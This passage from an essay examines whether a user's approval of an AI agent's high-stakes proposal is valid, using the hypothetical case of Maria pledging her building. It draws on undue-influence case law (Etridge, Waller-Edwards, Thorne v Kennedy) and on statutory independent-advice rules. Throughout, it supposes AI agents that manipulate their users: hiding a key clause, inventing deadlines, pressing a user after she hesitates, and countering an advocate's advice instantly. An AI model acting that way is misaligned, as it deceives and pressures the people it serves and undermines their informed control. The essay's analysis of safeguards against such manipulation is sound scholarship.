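Institutions routinely make rules of this kind. Besides age limits, Faden and Beauchamp mention rules that require a witness, or a day's wait between the request and the procedure. Like an age limit, a rule requiring independent advocates would invalidate some well-informed approvals, because judging each case separately is too unreliable. This drawback is one reason to care whether a less demanding safeguard would work.

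The rule would apply only when someone says yes. Dougherty argues that a refusal can have moral effect under less demanding conditions than consent requires. The refugee's thumbs-down could make it harder for the medic to justify moving them, even though a thumbs-up doesn't justify it. So Maria could refuse the pledge immediately, without anyone's advice.

### Variations on Maria's case

Several things are wrong with Maria's position at once, and changing them one at a time shows how much each matters.

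The agent's control of the information Maria receives matters more than its superior skill, though that skill makes the control harder to notice. If her accountant, who has no connection with the agent, had already studied the deal and explained the risks to her, the agent's skill would no longer cast doubt on her approval. Her approval would be doubtful, however, if the documents were in Dutch, which she can't read, and the agent wrote the only translation, even if it were no better at contracts than she is.

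A conflict of interest makes the problem worse, but the problem can exist without one. If the agent's maker earns a fee from the supplier, the maker has a reason to want Maria's approval, and she would reasonably expect to know about the fee. Even without the fee, the agent could leave out the crucial clause by mistake or settle on a style of summary that people tend to approve. And if the fee remained but Maria had the accountant's advice, the agent would be much like an ordinary salesperson, whom people deal with every day.

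If Maria had a month to answer, she could read the important parts, ask around, and notice that something was missing. The deadline leaves her no time for this. If the agent invented the deadline, the case resembles the ambush on television. If the supplier's offer really does lapse tonight, nobody has wronged her, but she is still badly placed to approve. Waiting is usually a safe default for her because she would only lose a contract, whereas the refugee could die if the medic waits.

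Some emergencies don't call for an advocate. Suppose thieves are emptying the firm's bank account at three in the morning, and the agent asks Maria for permission to freeze it. She can easily understand the request, and she can lift the freeze the next day. Even if she were too sleepy to understand it, the agent could justify the freeze by the need to protect her money.

### Patients and surgeons

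Patients validly consent to operations by surgeons whose knowledge they can't match, so it seems that Maria should be able to approve her agent's proposal.

Part of the answer is that a patient doesn't need the surgeon's knowledge. Dougherty argues that someone who can't grasp the nature of a side effect can still take responsibility for her ignorance if she knows that the side effect exists and roughly how likely and how bad it is. But the patient usually learns about those risks from the surgeon, who may also earn more by operating. She can depend on the other party for information just as much as Maria does.

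The more important difference is that other people can check a surgeon's work and hold her to account. Other doctors can examine the same patient, hospitals can compare results, and a surgeon who lies about risks can lose her licence. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can have good reason to follow an authority whose reasoning they don't understand, as long as they can assess its track record. According to Rost, this stops working if the authority can shape the measures used to assess it. Surgeons have little control over whether their patients recover, and other people record how many do. Maria has no comparable record for her agent, and it will take years to find out whether its advice on a five-year contract was good.

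This reply suggests that a patient's consent is doubtful if a private clinic presses her to book an expensive operation the same day and she has heard about the risks only from its sales staff. That seems correct. The reply also implies that some agents might not need an advocate for every major decision. If outsiders audited an agent's record on similar contracts, and its maker had to pay when its summaries were misleading, Maria would be in much the same position as an ordinary surgical patient.

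### Unwise choices

An advocate has no veto, so a rule that requires advice is less paternalistic than it may look. Adults are entitled to take foolish risks with their own property, and Maria can still make the pledge after hearing that it is a terrible idea.

The objection is harder to answer if Maria doesn't want advice at all. Dougherty accepts that a person's consent can still be valid when the other party has properly disclosed the facts and she chooses not to read them. People do this when they tick a box to say they have read terms and conditions that they skipped. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorize her doctor to make every decision about her treatment. If so, Maria should be able to do without an advocate.

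But turning down an advocate is also a decision, and the agent may have influenced it. If the agent tells her that a solicitor would cost £2,000 and probably lose her the deal, her waiver is as doubtful as her approval would be. It would be different if she had decided on her own, before the agent proposed anything, that she never wanted advice on contracts worth less than a certain amount. She would still need some idea of what she was risking, since Dougherty doubts that anyone can take responsibility for not knowing that the major risks exist or how large they are. The objection is a reason not to force advice on people who have knowingly declined it in advance, but it gives little support to letting an agent talk people out of advice on the spot. It also doesn't apply to the purchasing clerk, because she would be risking her employer's property.

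### Well-meaning systems

Suppose the agent wants what is best for Maria and can judge it better than she can. Another commenter on Kumar's post argues that consent assumes each person is the best available judge of her own well-being, and that this would no longer be true if a superintelligence shared her interests. The commenter would want such a system to steer them away from dangers too complicated for them to make an informed decision about. Someone who replied in the same discussion worries that this would be paternalistic.

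The commenter may be right about what such a system should do, but this doesn't show that Maria's approval would authorize the pledge. If the agent may pledge the building because doing so is good for her, then her welfare justifies the pledge and her click adds very little. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge of them. Rost also uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, on which even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people who can't effectively contest what the ruler does.

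A well-meaning agent can also be wrong about what Maria wants. It might not know that her father built the premises and that she would rather close the firm than lose them. She also needs some way to tell that the agent is well-meaning. If outsiders had tested it thoroughly and found that it served its users' interests, she would have less need of an advocate. If her only evidence is how helpful it seems, she is relying on the kind of indicator that Kumar describes.

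### How much consent the argument would void

Employees, tenants and customers constantly make agreements with parties who are more powerful and better informed. Kumar's own examples of consent under unequal power include advertising and representative democracy. If inequality were enough to void consent, few contracts or elections would be valid. Philosophers who worry about exploitation don't generally claim that it is enough. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that consent is morally valid in many standard cases of exploitation.

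Denying that someone has consented can also harm her. In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa (2024) discuss relationships with large imbalances of power, such as those between professors and students. They argue that the weaker party can fully consent and that the stronger party can still seriously wrong her. Telling her that she was incapable of consenting makes her choose between seeing that she was wronged and seeing herself as a full agent. They call losing the view of oneself as a full agent "agential demotion". One could similarly argue that Maria is a competent business owner whose approval stands even if the agent wronged her in getting it.

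The argument applies more narrowly than this objection suggests. Most tenants are weaker than their landlord but not outmatched, because they can read their lease. The proposed rule is also not a judgment of Maria's competence, since it is meant to correct the conditions under which the agent obtains her approval. It resembles a waiting period before surgery, which applies even to highly intelligent patients.

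The boundary is still not sharp. A customer talking to an AI sales assistant may be unable to check its claims while it adjusts its pitch to her reactions. She is outmatched under the definition whether she is buying a house or a pair of shoes. Requiring an independent advocate seems reasonable for the house but ridiculous for the shoes, so the argument needs a threshold for the stakes, which its premises don't supply. Rees and Ichikawa's approach may be better for smaller decisions. The approval would stand, and the developer would owe compensation if its system had manipulated the customer. This could also work for Maria if money would make up for losing the building and the developer could pay.

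## What independent advice is for: understanding or freedom from influence

The argument for independent advocates leaves open how much must be at stake before someone needs one, and whether the advocate's main job is to help the approver understand the decision or to free her from the other side's influence. English and Australian judges have worked on both problems for decades, mostly in disputes about mortgages and marriages. Their starting point is the doctrine of undue influence.

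### Undue influence

People try to influence each other's decisions all the time, and judges accept most of it. English common law originally let people escape an agreement only for duress, which meant blatant coercion such as violence. The courts of equity, which developed their own remedies alongside the common law, also asked how a person had come to agree, and refused to uphold the transaction if somebody had obtained her agreement by unacceptable means. Lord Nicholls explained this history in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001) (*Etridge*), a decision of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court.

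Undue influence can be open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, or it can arise when someone takes unfair advantage of a person who trusts or depends on them. In an 1881 case, a father who was short of money got his children to pledge their future share of a family settlement to pay his mortgage debts. There was no direct evidence that he had pressed them, but the judge inferred undue influence because the children were still partly under his control and knew little about business, and he didn't come to court to explain himself.

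Someone who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs, and that ordinary motives can't readily explain the transaction, the court will usually infer undue influence unless the other party can rebut it. Judges insist on the second requirement because they would otherwise have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent. If she succeeds, the transaction is voidable, meaning it stands until she has a court set it aside.

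English judges treat undue influence as a misuse of influence. Lord Nicholls warned them not to condemn a husband just for being too hopeful about his business. He distinguished this from cases where the husband explains a transaction inaccurately, or where his wife leaves the big financial decisions to him and he puts his own interests first. By this standard, Maria's agent could describe the supply contract with some enthusiasm, but it could not misdescribe the clause that puts her building at risk.

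### A wife's guarantee

*Etridge* combined eight appeals that began in much the same way. A husband, or his company, owed money to a bank, and the bank wanted the family home as security. Since the wife owned a share of the home, the bank needed her signature. By signing, she became a surety, someone liable for another person's debt. In seven appeals, the bank was trying to take possession of the home and the wife argued that she had signed under her husband's undue influence. In the eighth, a wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

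The bank in such a case usually hasn't influenced anyone and doesn't know what the husband said. The House of Lords wanted to protect wives without making their signatures worthless, because many small businesses raise money on the owner's home and banks won't lend against security they can't enforce. As a compromise, the judges required the bank to take certain steps whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. If it doesn't, it may lose its security. Lawyers say the offer puts the bank "on inquiry", though Lord Nicholls called this a misnomer, since the bank doesn't have to inquire into anything.

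The trigger is simply that a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts. On paper, she takes on a serious liability and gets nothing back, and a husband who is desperate for the loan may mislead or pressure her. The trigger applies even if the bank has no evidence that this husband has done either. Lord Nicholls thought that most such guarantees were probably innocent, because a wife often has good reason to support the business that provides the family's income. The same trigger applies to husbands who guarantee their wives' debts, unmarried couples, and anyone else whose relationship with the debtor is not commercial.

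Why not make the bank find out whether the husband has misused his influence? Lord Nicholls answered that many wives would be outraged by the questions, that solicitors are not equipped to investigate marriages, and that the cost would be out of proportion to the number of wives who need protection. The bank's steps are meant to make undue influence less likely, whether or not anybody can detect it:

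1. The bank contacts the wife directly. It tells her that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and that the purpose is to stop her from disputing the documents later. It asks her to choose the solicitor and waits for her answer.
2. It sends the solicitor the financial facts, including the purpose of the loan, what the husband already owes, and the amount and terms of any new borrowing. If the husband won't let the bank share these, the deal can't go ahead.
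3. If it suspects that he has misled her or that she isn't acting freely, it tells her solicitor why.
4. It obtains the solicitor's written confirmation that he has explained the documents and what they could mean for her in practice.

A bank that skips these steps doesn't automatically lose its security. Lord Hobhouse, another of the judges, pointed out that the wife must first prove undue influence, and if she can't, she is liable whatever the bank did. Skipping the steps only stops the bank from claiming it didn't know about the influence. Under the much stricter proposal for AI approvals, an outmatched person's approval would never count without advice, even if nobody had influenced her improperly.

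### The solicitor's job

Several of the wives complained that they had received almost no useful advice, and their lawyers described the system as a charade. The House of Lords responded by setting out minimum requirements. The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and speak in ordinary language. He begins by explaining that he is there because the bank will rely on his involvement if she later says that she didn't understand or that her husband overbore her.

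He then explains what the documents are, and that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. He goes through the size of her liability, the main terms, the bank's power to increase the loan without asking her, and any other assets that could repay the debt. He tells her she has a choice. Finally, he asks whether she wants to go ahead or would rather have him negotiate, perhaps for a lower limit on what she might owe. He can't send the bank its confirmation without her permission, and he should refuse to send it if the bank withholds information he needs.

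Advice like this would cover most of what Dougherty thinks Maria must know about the risks and alternatives. A solicitor might suggest an alternative she hadn't considered, such as offering the supplier a deposit instead of the building.

In the Court of Appeal's view, a solicitor had to satisfy himself that the wife was free from improper influence and that the transaction was one she could sensibly be advised to enter. Otherwise, he had to advise against it and stop acting for her if she persisted. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far. A solicitor who thinks the guarantee is a bad idea should tell her so and give his reasons, but the decision is hers, and she may make an unwise one. He quoted a judge who wrote in 1911 that independent advice does not mean "independent and competent approval". The solicitor should decline to act further only if it is "glaringly obvious" that someone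 is grievously wronging her.

This leaves the wife who understands everything but signs because her husband has worn her down. Lord Nicholls accepted that a person can fully understand a transaction, such as a large gift, and still be acting under someone else's undue influence. Outside advice may or may not free her from that influence, and a court has to decide from all the evidence whether it did. The advice required by *Etridge* is better at informing people than at freeing them. Lord Bingham accepted that the bank's steps should almost eliminate the risk that a husband has misled his wife about the facts, but only reduce the risk that he has coerced her.

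### A simple trigger

*Etridge* left some doubt about loans that benefit both partners but also pay off the debts of one. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) reviews two older cases at opposite extremes. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, a wife agreed to mortgage the family home for the overdraft of a company in which only her husband had an interest. He told her that the mortgage was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks, but the overdraft went above £154,000. The bank could enforce the mortgage only up to £60,000. In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, a husband used undue influence to get his wife to join him in a loan. The loan was supposedly for a second home, but he bought shares and lost money. She was still bound, because the bank saw an ordinary joint loan and had no reason to suspect anything.

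Catherine Waller-Edwards's loan fell between the two. When she began a relationship with Nicholas Bishop, a builder, in 2011, she had £150,000 in savings and a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building. In 2013, they remortgaged that house for £384,000. The bank believed most of the money would pay off an existing mortgage and buy the couple another home. It also required Bishop to clear £39,500 of his own car and credit card debts. The relationship ended, the couple fell into arrears, and the bank tried to take the house.

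The trial judge found that Bishop had obtained her agreement by undue influence. But only about a tenth of the loan was for his personal debts, and the judge didn't think this was enough to trigger the bank's duties. The Court of Appeal agreed. It held that courts should look at a mixed loan as a whole and decide, as a matter of "fact and degree", whether it was really for one partner's purposes.

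The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this test. It held that in a non-commercial relationship, the bank must follow the *Etridge* steps whenever it can see that more than a trivial part of the loan will pay off one borrower's debts. Lady Simler, who gave the judgment, reasoned that the bank either takes these steps or doesn't, so a sliding scale for deciding when they are required would make little sense. Guaranteeing a partner's debt is also no safer when the same loan pays for something the couple share.

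Lady Simler also thought the trigger should depend on something the bank can see. The Court of Appeal had wondered whether Waller-Edwards might have benefited from the car or the credit card. A bank can't easily know that, but it can tell from the paperwork that she is taking on someone else's debt and getting nothing in return. Its staff can then apply the rule to thousands of loans without judging each couple's finances. The bank's barrister objected that more borrowers would have to pay for advice and wait for their loans. Lady Simler replied that the bank had produced no evidence of serious cost or delay, and that sending a standard letter was easier than going to court later.

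The trigger caught this case almost by accident. The bank didn't know that £142,000 of the loan would go to Bishop's ex-wife as a divorce payment, and its underwriter said it would have insisted on independent advice if it had known. The trigger was met instead because Bishop had declared debts on a car and a credit card. A simple trigger can work without identifying the actual wrong, as long as it picks out transactions where such wrongs are more common. But it also misses cases. If Bishop had had no debts of his own to declare, the bank would probably have owed Waller-Edwards nothing, like the lender in *Pitt*.

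In *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail*, a comment written before the Supreme Court ruled, Rowan (2025) argues that the law rewards banks for knowing little about their customers. In one of her examples, a man got his partner, who had cerebral palsy and intellectual limitations, to secure more than £100,000 of borrowing, mainly for his new business. He told the broker that she was a director, which made the loan look commercial. The judge set the transaction aside because the broker had met her and noticed that she was passive and did not understand. If nobody had met her, the lender would have been safe. Rowan would make lenders ask about each customer's situation even when a loan looks joint. The Supreme Court did not go that far, but it said that banks can't ignore obvious warning signs.

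A rule for AI approvals could create the same bad incentive if it required developers to provide an advocate only when they knew a user was confused. Developers would then have a reason not to find out. Requiring an advocate for certain actions, such as pledging a building, regardless of what the developer knows, would avoid this.

### Advice that a client ignored

Waller-Edwards never had an adviser of her own, since one solicitor acted for her, Bishop and the bank. The client in the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) had an independent specialist whose advice nobody faulted. Mr Kennedy was a 67-year-old property developer with at least $18 million. Ms Thorne was 36 and had almost nothing. They met online in 2006, and she moved to Australia the next year to marry him. (Both names are pseudonyms.)

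About eleven days before the wedding, Kennedy told Thorne they were going to see solicitors about an agreement, and that there would be no wedding unless she signed it. The next day he drove her to the solicitor and waited in the car. By then her parents and sister had flown in from Eastern Europe, and her dress was ready. Under the agreement, she would get nothing if the couple separated within three years, and a single payment of $50,000 if they separated later without having children.

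The solicitor told Thorne not to sign the agreement. Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen, but signed it four days before the wedding. In November the solicitor urged Thorne not to sign a second, nearly identical agreement. Kennedy phoned during their meeting to ask how much longer Thorne would be, and Thorne signed the same day. After the couple separated in 2011, Thorne asked a court to set both agreements aside.

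All seven High Court judges set the agreements aside, and five found undue influence. These five accepted the trial judge's finding that Thorne had believed she had no choice. Without the marriage, she would have had no job, visa, home or community in Australia. They held that a choice can be unfree even if the person understands it and still has some will of her own. Whether it is free depends on how far something constrained her ability to assess her alternatives and decide between them. Thorne had understood her solicitor's warning, and they held that her signing anyway could itself be evidence of undue influence.

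Justice Gordon disagreed that there was undue influence. She reasoned that Thorne understood she had to sign or lose the marriage and chose the marriage, and that having few options did not mean her will was impaired. Gordon instead set the agreements aside for unconscionable conduct, a ground the other judges also accepted. It applies when one party knowingly exploits another's special disadvantage. Kennedy had largely created Thorne's disadvantage by bringing her to Australia and revealing the terms only days before the wedding.

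The disagreement matters when an approver is under time pressure. Suppose the agent could have shown Maria the contract a month ago but held it back until this afternoon. She might reason soundly that she must approve the pledge today or lose the deal. On Gordon's view, nothing would be wrong with Maria's will, and her complaint would be about how the agent put her in that position.

Maher and Puttick (2020), in *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, point out that the decision may create perverse incentives, because the more strongly a solicitor advises against signing, the better the client's chances of escaping the agreement later. A client could therefore accept terrible terms for a short-term benefit, expecting a court to release her from them. Other commentators worry that the decision treats adults as incapable of making decisions even after good advice.

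The High Court treated ignoring advice as one circumstance among several, so these worries are less serious than they would be if it were enough to undo an agreement. The judges also relied on Thorne's dependence on Kennedy, Kennedy's refusal to negotiate anything important, the rush, and the gross unfairness of the terms. A man who ignores his lawyer and buys a failing vineyard because he has always wanted one has an ordinary motive, however foolish the purchase. The other party still can't be sure in advance how a court will read the motive.

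Similarly, Maria's approval could still count if she went against her advocate's advice. But if the advocate told her the pledge was a terrible idea and she approved it a minute later, after one more message from the agent, that would be a reason to look at the message.

### Informing and freeing

Maher and Puttick ask two questions about advice in such cases. The first is whether it is meant to inform the weaker party, so that she understands the transaction, or to free her from influence, so that the decision is her own. The second is whether courts judge the advice by whether it actually achieved this or by whether the other side could reasonably believe it had. Combining the answers gives four possible tests of Maria's approval after she has seen a solicitor.

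| Purpose of the advice | Judged by her actual state | Judged by the other side's reasonable belief |
|---|---|---|
| To inform | Did Maria understand the pledge? | Did the other side have good reason to think that she understood it? |
| To free | Was the decision her own? | Did the other side have good reason to think that it was her own? |

The judges in *Thorne* asked whether Ms Thorne's decision had really been her own, whereas the steps in *Etridge* are mainly used to check whether the bank had good reason to think that the wife understood.

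Maher and Puttick argue that advice should free the weaker party, and how it can do so depends on what is wrong. If she has poor English or no experience of business, a clear explanation may be enough to free her. If she is under the influence of someone she depends on, an explanation probably won't help much, and the adviser has to tell her whether the transaction is wise. If all her options are bad, advice usually can't help, although it may occasionally reveal an option she had overlooked.

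Maria could have all three problems. She doesn't understand the 400 pages, which a solicitor can explain. If the agent has also talked her into wanting the deal, the solicitor needs to give her an opinion on whether the pledge is sensible, because a neutral summary would leave the agent's recommendation as the only one she has heard. And if her main difficulty is the deadline, the solicitor may help most by phoning the supplier to ask for another week.

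Maher and Puttick cite an English judge's view that an adviser must know all the material facts to free someone from undue influence. The 1997 case concerned Miss Burch, a junior employee who had pledged her flat and given an unlimited guarantee for her employer's overdraft. A solicitor who read only the agent's summary of Maria's contract would not meet the judge's standard.

### Two parties or three

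Maher and Puttick also distinguish cases by who is relying on the agreement. In a two-party case, the person who exerted the influence relies on it, as Kennedy did. In a three-party case, someone else does, such as a bank relying on a wife's guarantee when her husband influenced her. Courts are more lenient towards the bank because it acted in good faith and can't know what happened within the marriage, so they judge it by what it could reasonably believe. The five judges in *Thorne* expressly limited their discussion to two-party cases.

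Independent advice protects the bank as well as the wife in a three-party case. Lord Nicholls wanted the bank to tell the wife that it needed her solicitor's confirmation "for its own protection". The UK Supreme Court instead wrote "for her own protection" when it summarised his steps in 2025. Both are true, but Lord Nicholls's wording gives her a clearer warning of how the bank may later use the advice against her.

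An AI approval can be either kind of case, depending on who relies on it. The supplier would rely on Maria's approval to enforce the pledge. If the supplier is honest and knows nothing about how the agent persuaded her, this is a three-party case, with the agent in the husband's position and the supplier in the bank's. In the fee variant, the supplier pays the agent's maker for deals, so it looks less like an innocent bank and more like a lender that English courts would hold responsible for a husband's wrongdoing because he was acting as the lender's agent.

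The developer would also use the same approval to claim that the pledge was Maria's decision and any loss is hers. This is much closer to a two-party case, because the developer built the system that influenced her. The relationship between user and developer also matters more for AI approvals in general, since many of them involve no outside party. For example, when an agent asks to delete a user's files, the only parties are the user and the people behind the agent.

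*Thorne* is therefore a better model than *Etridge* for what a developer should have to show. A developer shouldn't escape responsibility by proving that Maria spoke to a solicitor if the agent's influence still decided the matter. This may seem unfair to developers, who can't read minds and need to know when they may go ahead. Maher and Puttick's preferred rule for guarantees by wives offers a compromise. The advice would have to free the weaker party from influence, but courts would judge whether it did by what the other side could reasonably believe.

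That would be a demanding standard for a developer because, unlike a bank, which has no transcript of what a husband told his wife, it can have a record of everything the agent showed Maria, the doubts she raised, and how the agent answered them. If that record shows that the agent pressed her after she hesitated, the developer could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the decision was her own. The developer should neither see nor control her conversations with the advocate, just as the House of Lords meant the bank to have no knowledge of or control over what the solicitor told the wife.

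The purchasing clerk's employer is harder to classify. It chose the agent and may have set how fast she works, so if it later blames her for a bad approval, it is relying on a decision it helped shape. English judges recognised in Miss Burch's case that an employer can have influence over an employee, although Miss Burch had risked her own home and the clerk is risking her employer's money.

### Marriages, loans and AI agents

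English law as it stands would not require anyone to make sure that Maria had advice. *Etridge* applies when someone takes on another person's debt for nothing, whereas Maria would be pledging her firm's property for her firm's own contract. The House of Lords also excluded commercial guarantees, on the ground that people in business can look after themselves and understand the risks. Anyone who wants to extend the rule to Maria has to explain why this reasoning fails. The best explanation is probably that business experience prepares her to deal with other traders, whose claims she can usually check, but not with a system that outmatches her. According to Rowan, many banks now require independent advice for commercial guarantors too, which suggests that they do not fully rely on the exclusion.

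The agent's influence over Maria also has a different source. Thorne depended on Kennedy for her home and her right to stay in the country, and no solicitor could change that. Maria can stop using her agent, and its influence probably comes mostly from what it tells her and what it leaves out. Good information may therefore free her from that influence more often than it frees a spouse. This would be less true of someone who couldn't run her business without the agent.

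An agent could also quickly undo the effect of advice. A husband can argue with his wife after she has seen the solicitor, but he may not remember the details of the advice or know how to answer it. An agent could reply to every point in the advocate's report within seconds. The High Court of Australia listed time to reflect on advice among the factors that matter for marriage agreements. Maria's time to reflect would have to include a period when the agent can't send her anything.

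In a guarantee case, the solicitor gets the financial facts from the bank, whose records don't depend on the husband's account. Maria's advocate could likewise ask the supplier for the contract. But for many of an agent's actions, such as moving files between folders, the agent's own log may be the only record. The second *Etridge* step would then need something like the separate recorder that Hossain and colleagues used.

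Another difficulty is that an agent may have no interests of its own to put first. English judges look for misuse of influence, so if the agent had misled Maria by accident, a developer could reply that nobody misused anything. The five judges in *Thorne* held that pressure can amount to undue influence even if it isn't improper, because the test is its effect on the weaker party's choice. Their approach suits AI agents better because nobody has to work out what the agent intended.

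Timing may be the most important difference. Waller-Edwards signed her mortgage in 2013 and won in the Supreme Court in 2025. A court can still act twelve years later because its remedy is to stop the bank from enforcing the mortgage. It can do much less once an agent has sent money abroad, deleted files, or emailed a confidential document to a competitor. If an approver needs advice to free her from an agent's influence before an action like that, the advice has to reach her before she answers.

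## How strongly the law requires advice

The *Etridge* steps give a wife a solicitor and leave the decision to her. Some laws do less for the weaker party, and others do much more. In the United States, an employer who wants an older employee to give up age-discrimination claims only has to tell her to see a lawyer and give her time to decide. In England, a child's settlement is not binding until a judge approves it, even if lawyers on both sides recommend it. The table ranks six rules by how much has to happen before the stronger party can rely on the deal.

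| Requirement | Trigger | Who pays | What the adviser must do | Can the person go against the advice? | If the step is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice to see a lawyer, and time to think (US) | A worker aged 40 or over gives up age-discrimination claims | The worker, unless the employer offers | Nothing specified | Yes, and she needn't get any | She can still sue |
| Advice received (Great Britain) | An employee gives up the right to go to an employment tribunal | Not specified, but employers usually do | Explain the terms and their effect | Yes | Her promise is void |
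| A lawyer for certain terms, and a week's wait (California) | A couple agree before marriage to limit support after divorce | Not specified | Represent her when she signs | Yes | The support terms don't bind her |
| Proof of advice before a transfer (Great Britain) | A pension scheme member swaps certain benefits for flexible ones | Usually the member | Advise on that type of transaction | Yes | The trustees may face a penalty, but the transfer stands |
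| Representatives who can refuse (Delaware) | A controlling stockholder makes a deal with the company | The company | Negotiate, then approve or reject | The representatives decide | The controller needs a stockholder vote or a fair deal |
| Approval by a court (England and Wales) | Someone settles a claim by or against a child, or an adult who lacks capacity | Normally the defendant | Give the judge an opinion on the settlement | Only if the judge approves | The settlement is invalid |

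### Telling someone to see a lawyer

American employers often offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise not to sue. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 restricts these promises. An employee can give up an age discrimination claim only if her waiver is "knowing and voluntary", and the Act sets minimum conditions for meeting that standard (Federal Register, 1998).

Under the conditions reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Waiver of rights or claims*, the employer must write the agreement so that the employee, or an average employee in her position, can understand it. The agreement must refer to her rights under the age-discrimination law and can't cover claims that arise after she signs. She must get something she wasn't already owed, and the employer must advise her in writing to consult a lawyer before signing. The law firm Wilentz's *21 Days or 45 Days* (2025) explains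 that she gets at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if the employer is dismissing a group. After signing, she has seven days to change her mind, according to a court opinion published by Justia.

Nobody has to make sure that the employee sees a lawyer, and she can sign on the first day. But the employer must explicitly advise her to consult one. *Waiving Age-Related Discrimination Claims* describes a release in which employees declared that they had enough time and opportunity to consult a lawyer. The release didn't comply, because it never advised them to consult one. A box on Maria's screen saying "I have had the chance to take advice" would have the same defect.

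Three weeks would give Maria time to find a solicitor. If she didn't find one, she would still know only what the agent had told her about the contract.

A right to revoke works only while the parties can still undo the deal. If an employee revokes a release within a week, the employer can keep its money and is roughly back where it started, but an AI agent can't take back a sent email in the same way.

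### Advice that an employee has received

British law requires more when an employee settles a dispute with her employer. Under section 203 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, as it stood in September 2024, a promise not to bring a claim before an employment tribunal is generally void unless she has received independent advice. The adviser must explain the terms and effect of the agreement, especially how it affects her ability to bring a claim. He must also have insurance or a professional indemnity that covers her loss if his advice is bad. The agreement must be in writing, identify him, and relate to the particular dispute.

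The adviser can be a lawyer, or someone whom a trade union or advice centre has certified as competent. The adviser can't work for the employer or act for it in the matter. The Act doesn't stop the employer from paying for the advice, and according to Mondaq's *Consultation on limiting the use of non-disclosure agreements in the UK*, employers in practice pay for advice on settlements. They have good reason to, because the promise they are paying for in the settlement isn't binding without the advice.

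The adviser has to explain what the employee is giving up, but section 203 doesn't require him to say whether £5,000 is a fair price for it. This advice informs her but doesn't necessarily free her from pressure. She can also settle without an adviser if a conciliation officer, a neutral official who helps the two sides reach agreement, has taken action in the case.

In April 2026, the British government proposed stricter conditions for confidentiality agreements about harassment and discrimination at work. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Inside the consultation on NDAs in workplace harassment and discrimination cases* (2026) explains that the worker would need written advice and would then have to tell her employer in writing that she wanted the agreement. She could withdraw within 14 days. The government was unsure whether employers should be allowed to suggest confidentiality, since a suggestion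 might pressure her but a ban might keep her from learning about an option. In November, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026) announced strict limits on these agreements. The reforms take effect in January 2027, according to *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson* (Jones, 2026).

The written statement would be a useful addition to AI approvals. If Maria, after seeing her solicitor, had to say in her own words what she wanted the agent to do, her answer would be better evidence of her wishes than a click.

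### A lawyer and a week's wait

California has a general rule for premarital agreements and a stricter one for terms about spousal support, the payments one spouse may owe the other after a divorce. Under the general rule, in Public.Law's *Family Code section 1615*, a court treats a person's signature as involuntary unless it finds that she had her own lawyer or properly declined one. To decline properly, she must be told at least seven days before signing to get a lawyer, and must then waive representation in a separate document. She must also receive a written explanation of the rights she is giving up, in a language she is proficient in.

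Under Public.Law's *Family Code section 1612*, the spousal support terms don't bind her if she signed without a lawyer. Even if she had one, a court won't enforce the terms if they are unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, when it is asked to apply them. The couple also can't use the agreement to reduce a child's right to support, because that right isn't theirs to give away.

At least seven days must also pass between her first seeing the final agreement and signing it. Starting in 2020, the bill *CA AB1380* (LegiScan) applied this wait to people who already have lawyers, so the week is apparently for thinking as well as for finding advice. Changes to the substance restart the wait, but minor changes to the wording don't. A similar rule would stop Maria's agent from slipping in a new term on the last evening.

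Ms Thorne signed about six days after her first visit to the solicitor, so she would probably have been a day short of California's seven-day minimum. Waiting another day would hardly have made her less dependent on Mr Kennedy.

The California Court of Appeal's *Peter J. Last v. The Superior Court of Orange County* (2023) concerned an agreement that no judge had yet ruled valid or invalid. Before Peter and Debra Last married in 2002, Debra gave up any right to support. In return, Peter promised her a share of the equity in his house and payments that would total $52,500 by their fifteenth anniversary. When she filed for divorce in 2021, a judge ordered him to pay her $8,511 a month temporarily. He objected that the agreement appeared to meet the legal requirements and should bind her until someone proved otherwise.

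The court held instead that the law treats the agreement as involuntary unless a judge makes the required findings, and that the person who wants to enforce it must supply the evidence. The court also reasoned that cutting off support in the meantime could leave the poorer spouse unable to contest the agreement. If Peter later showed that it was valid, he could seek repayment. Under a similar presumption, the supplier couldn't take Maria's building until it had shown that she had proper advice.

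### A check before the transfer

Someone with a traditional British pension can usually count on a set income for life. If she swaps it for a pot of money she can draw on as she likes, she takes on the risk that it will run out. Section 48 of the *Pension Schemes Act 2015* requires the scheme's trustees or managers to check that she has received independent advice before they allow the swap. The adviser must have permission under financial services law to give this advice, which must be specific to the type of transaction. The government can exempt benefits below a certain value.

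The trustees check only that a pension scheme member has received advice, so she can transfer her pension even if the adviser recommended against it. But they hold the money until they have checked, so nobody has to rely on a court to undo a transfer made without advice. Software could similarly prevent an AI agent from signing a contract or sending a payment until an adviser confirms that advice was given.

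Under section 48, a trustee who doesn't take reasonable steps to carry out the check may face a civil penalty, but the transfer remains valid. The member can't undo it just by showing that nobody checked. One likely reason is that the money has gone to another scheme, which may have done nothing wrong.

Section 48 is therefore stricter than section 203 before the deal and weaker after it. Which approach is better depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. A tribunal can easily ignore an invalid promise not to sue, but a rule voiding the deletion of Maria's files wouldn't bring them back.

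### Representatives who can refuse

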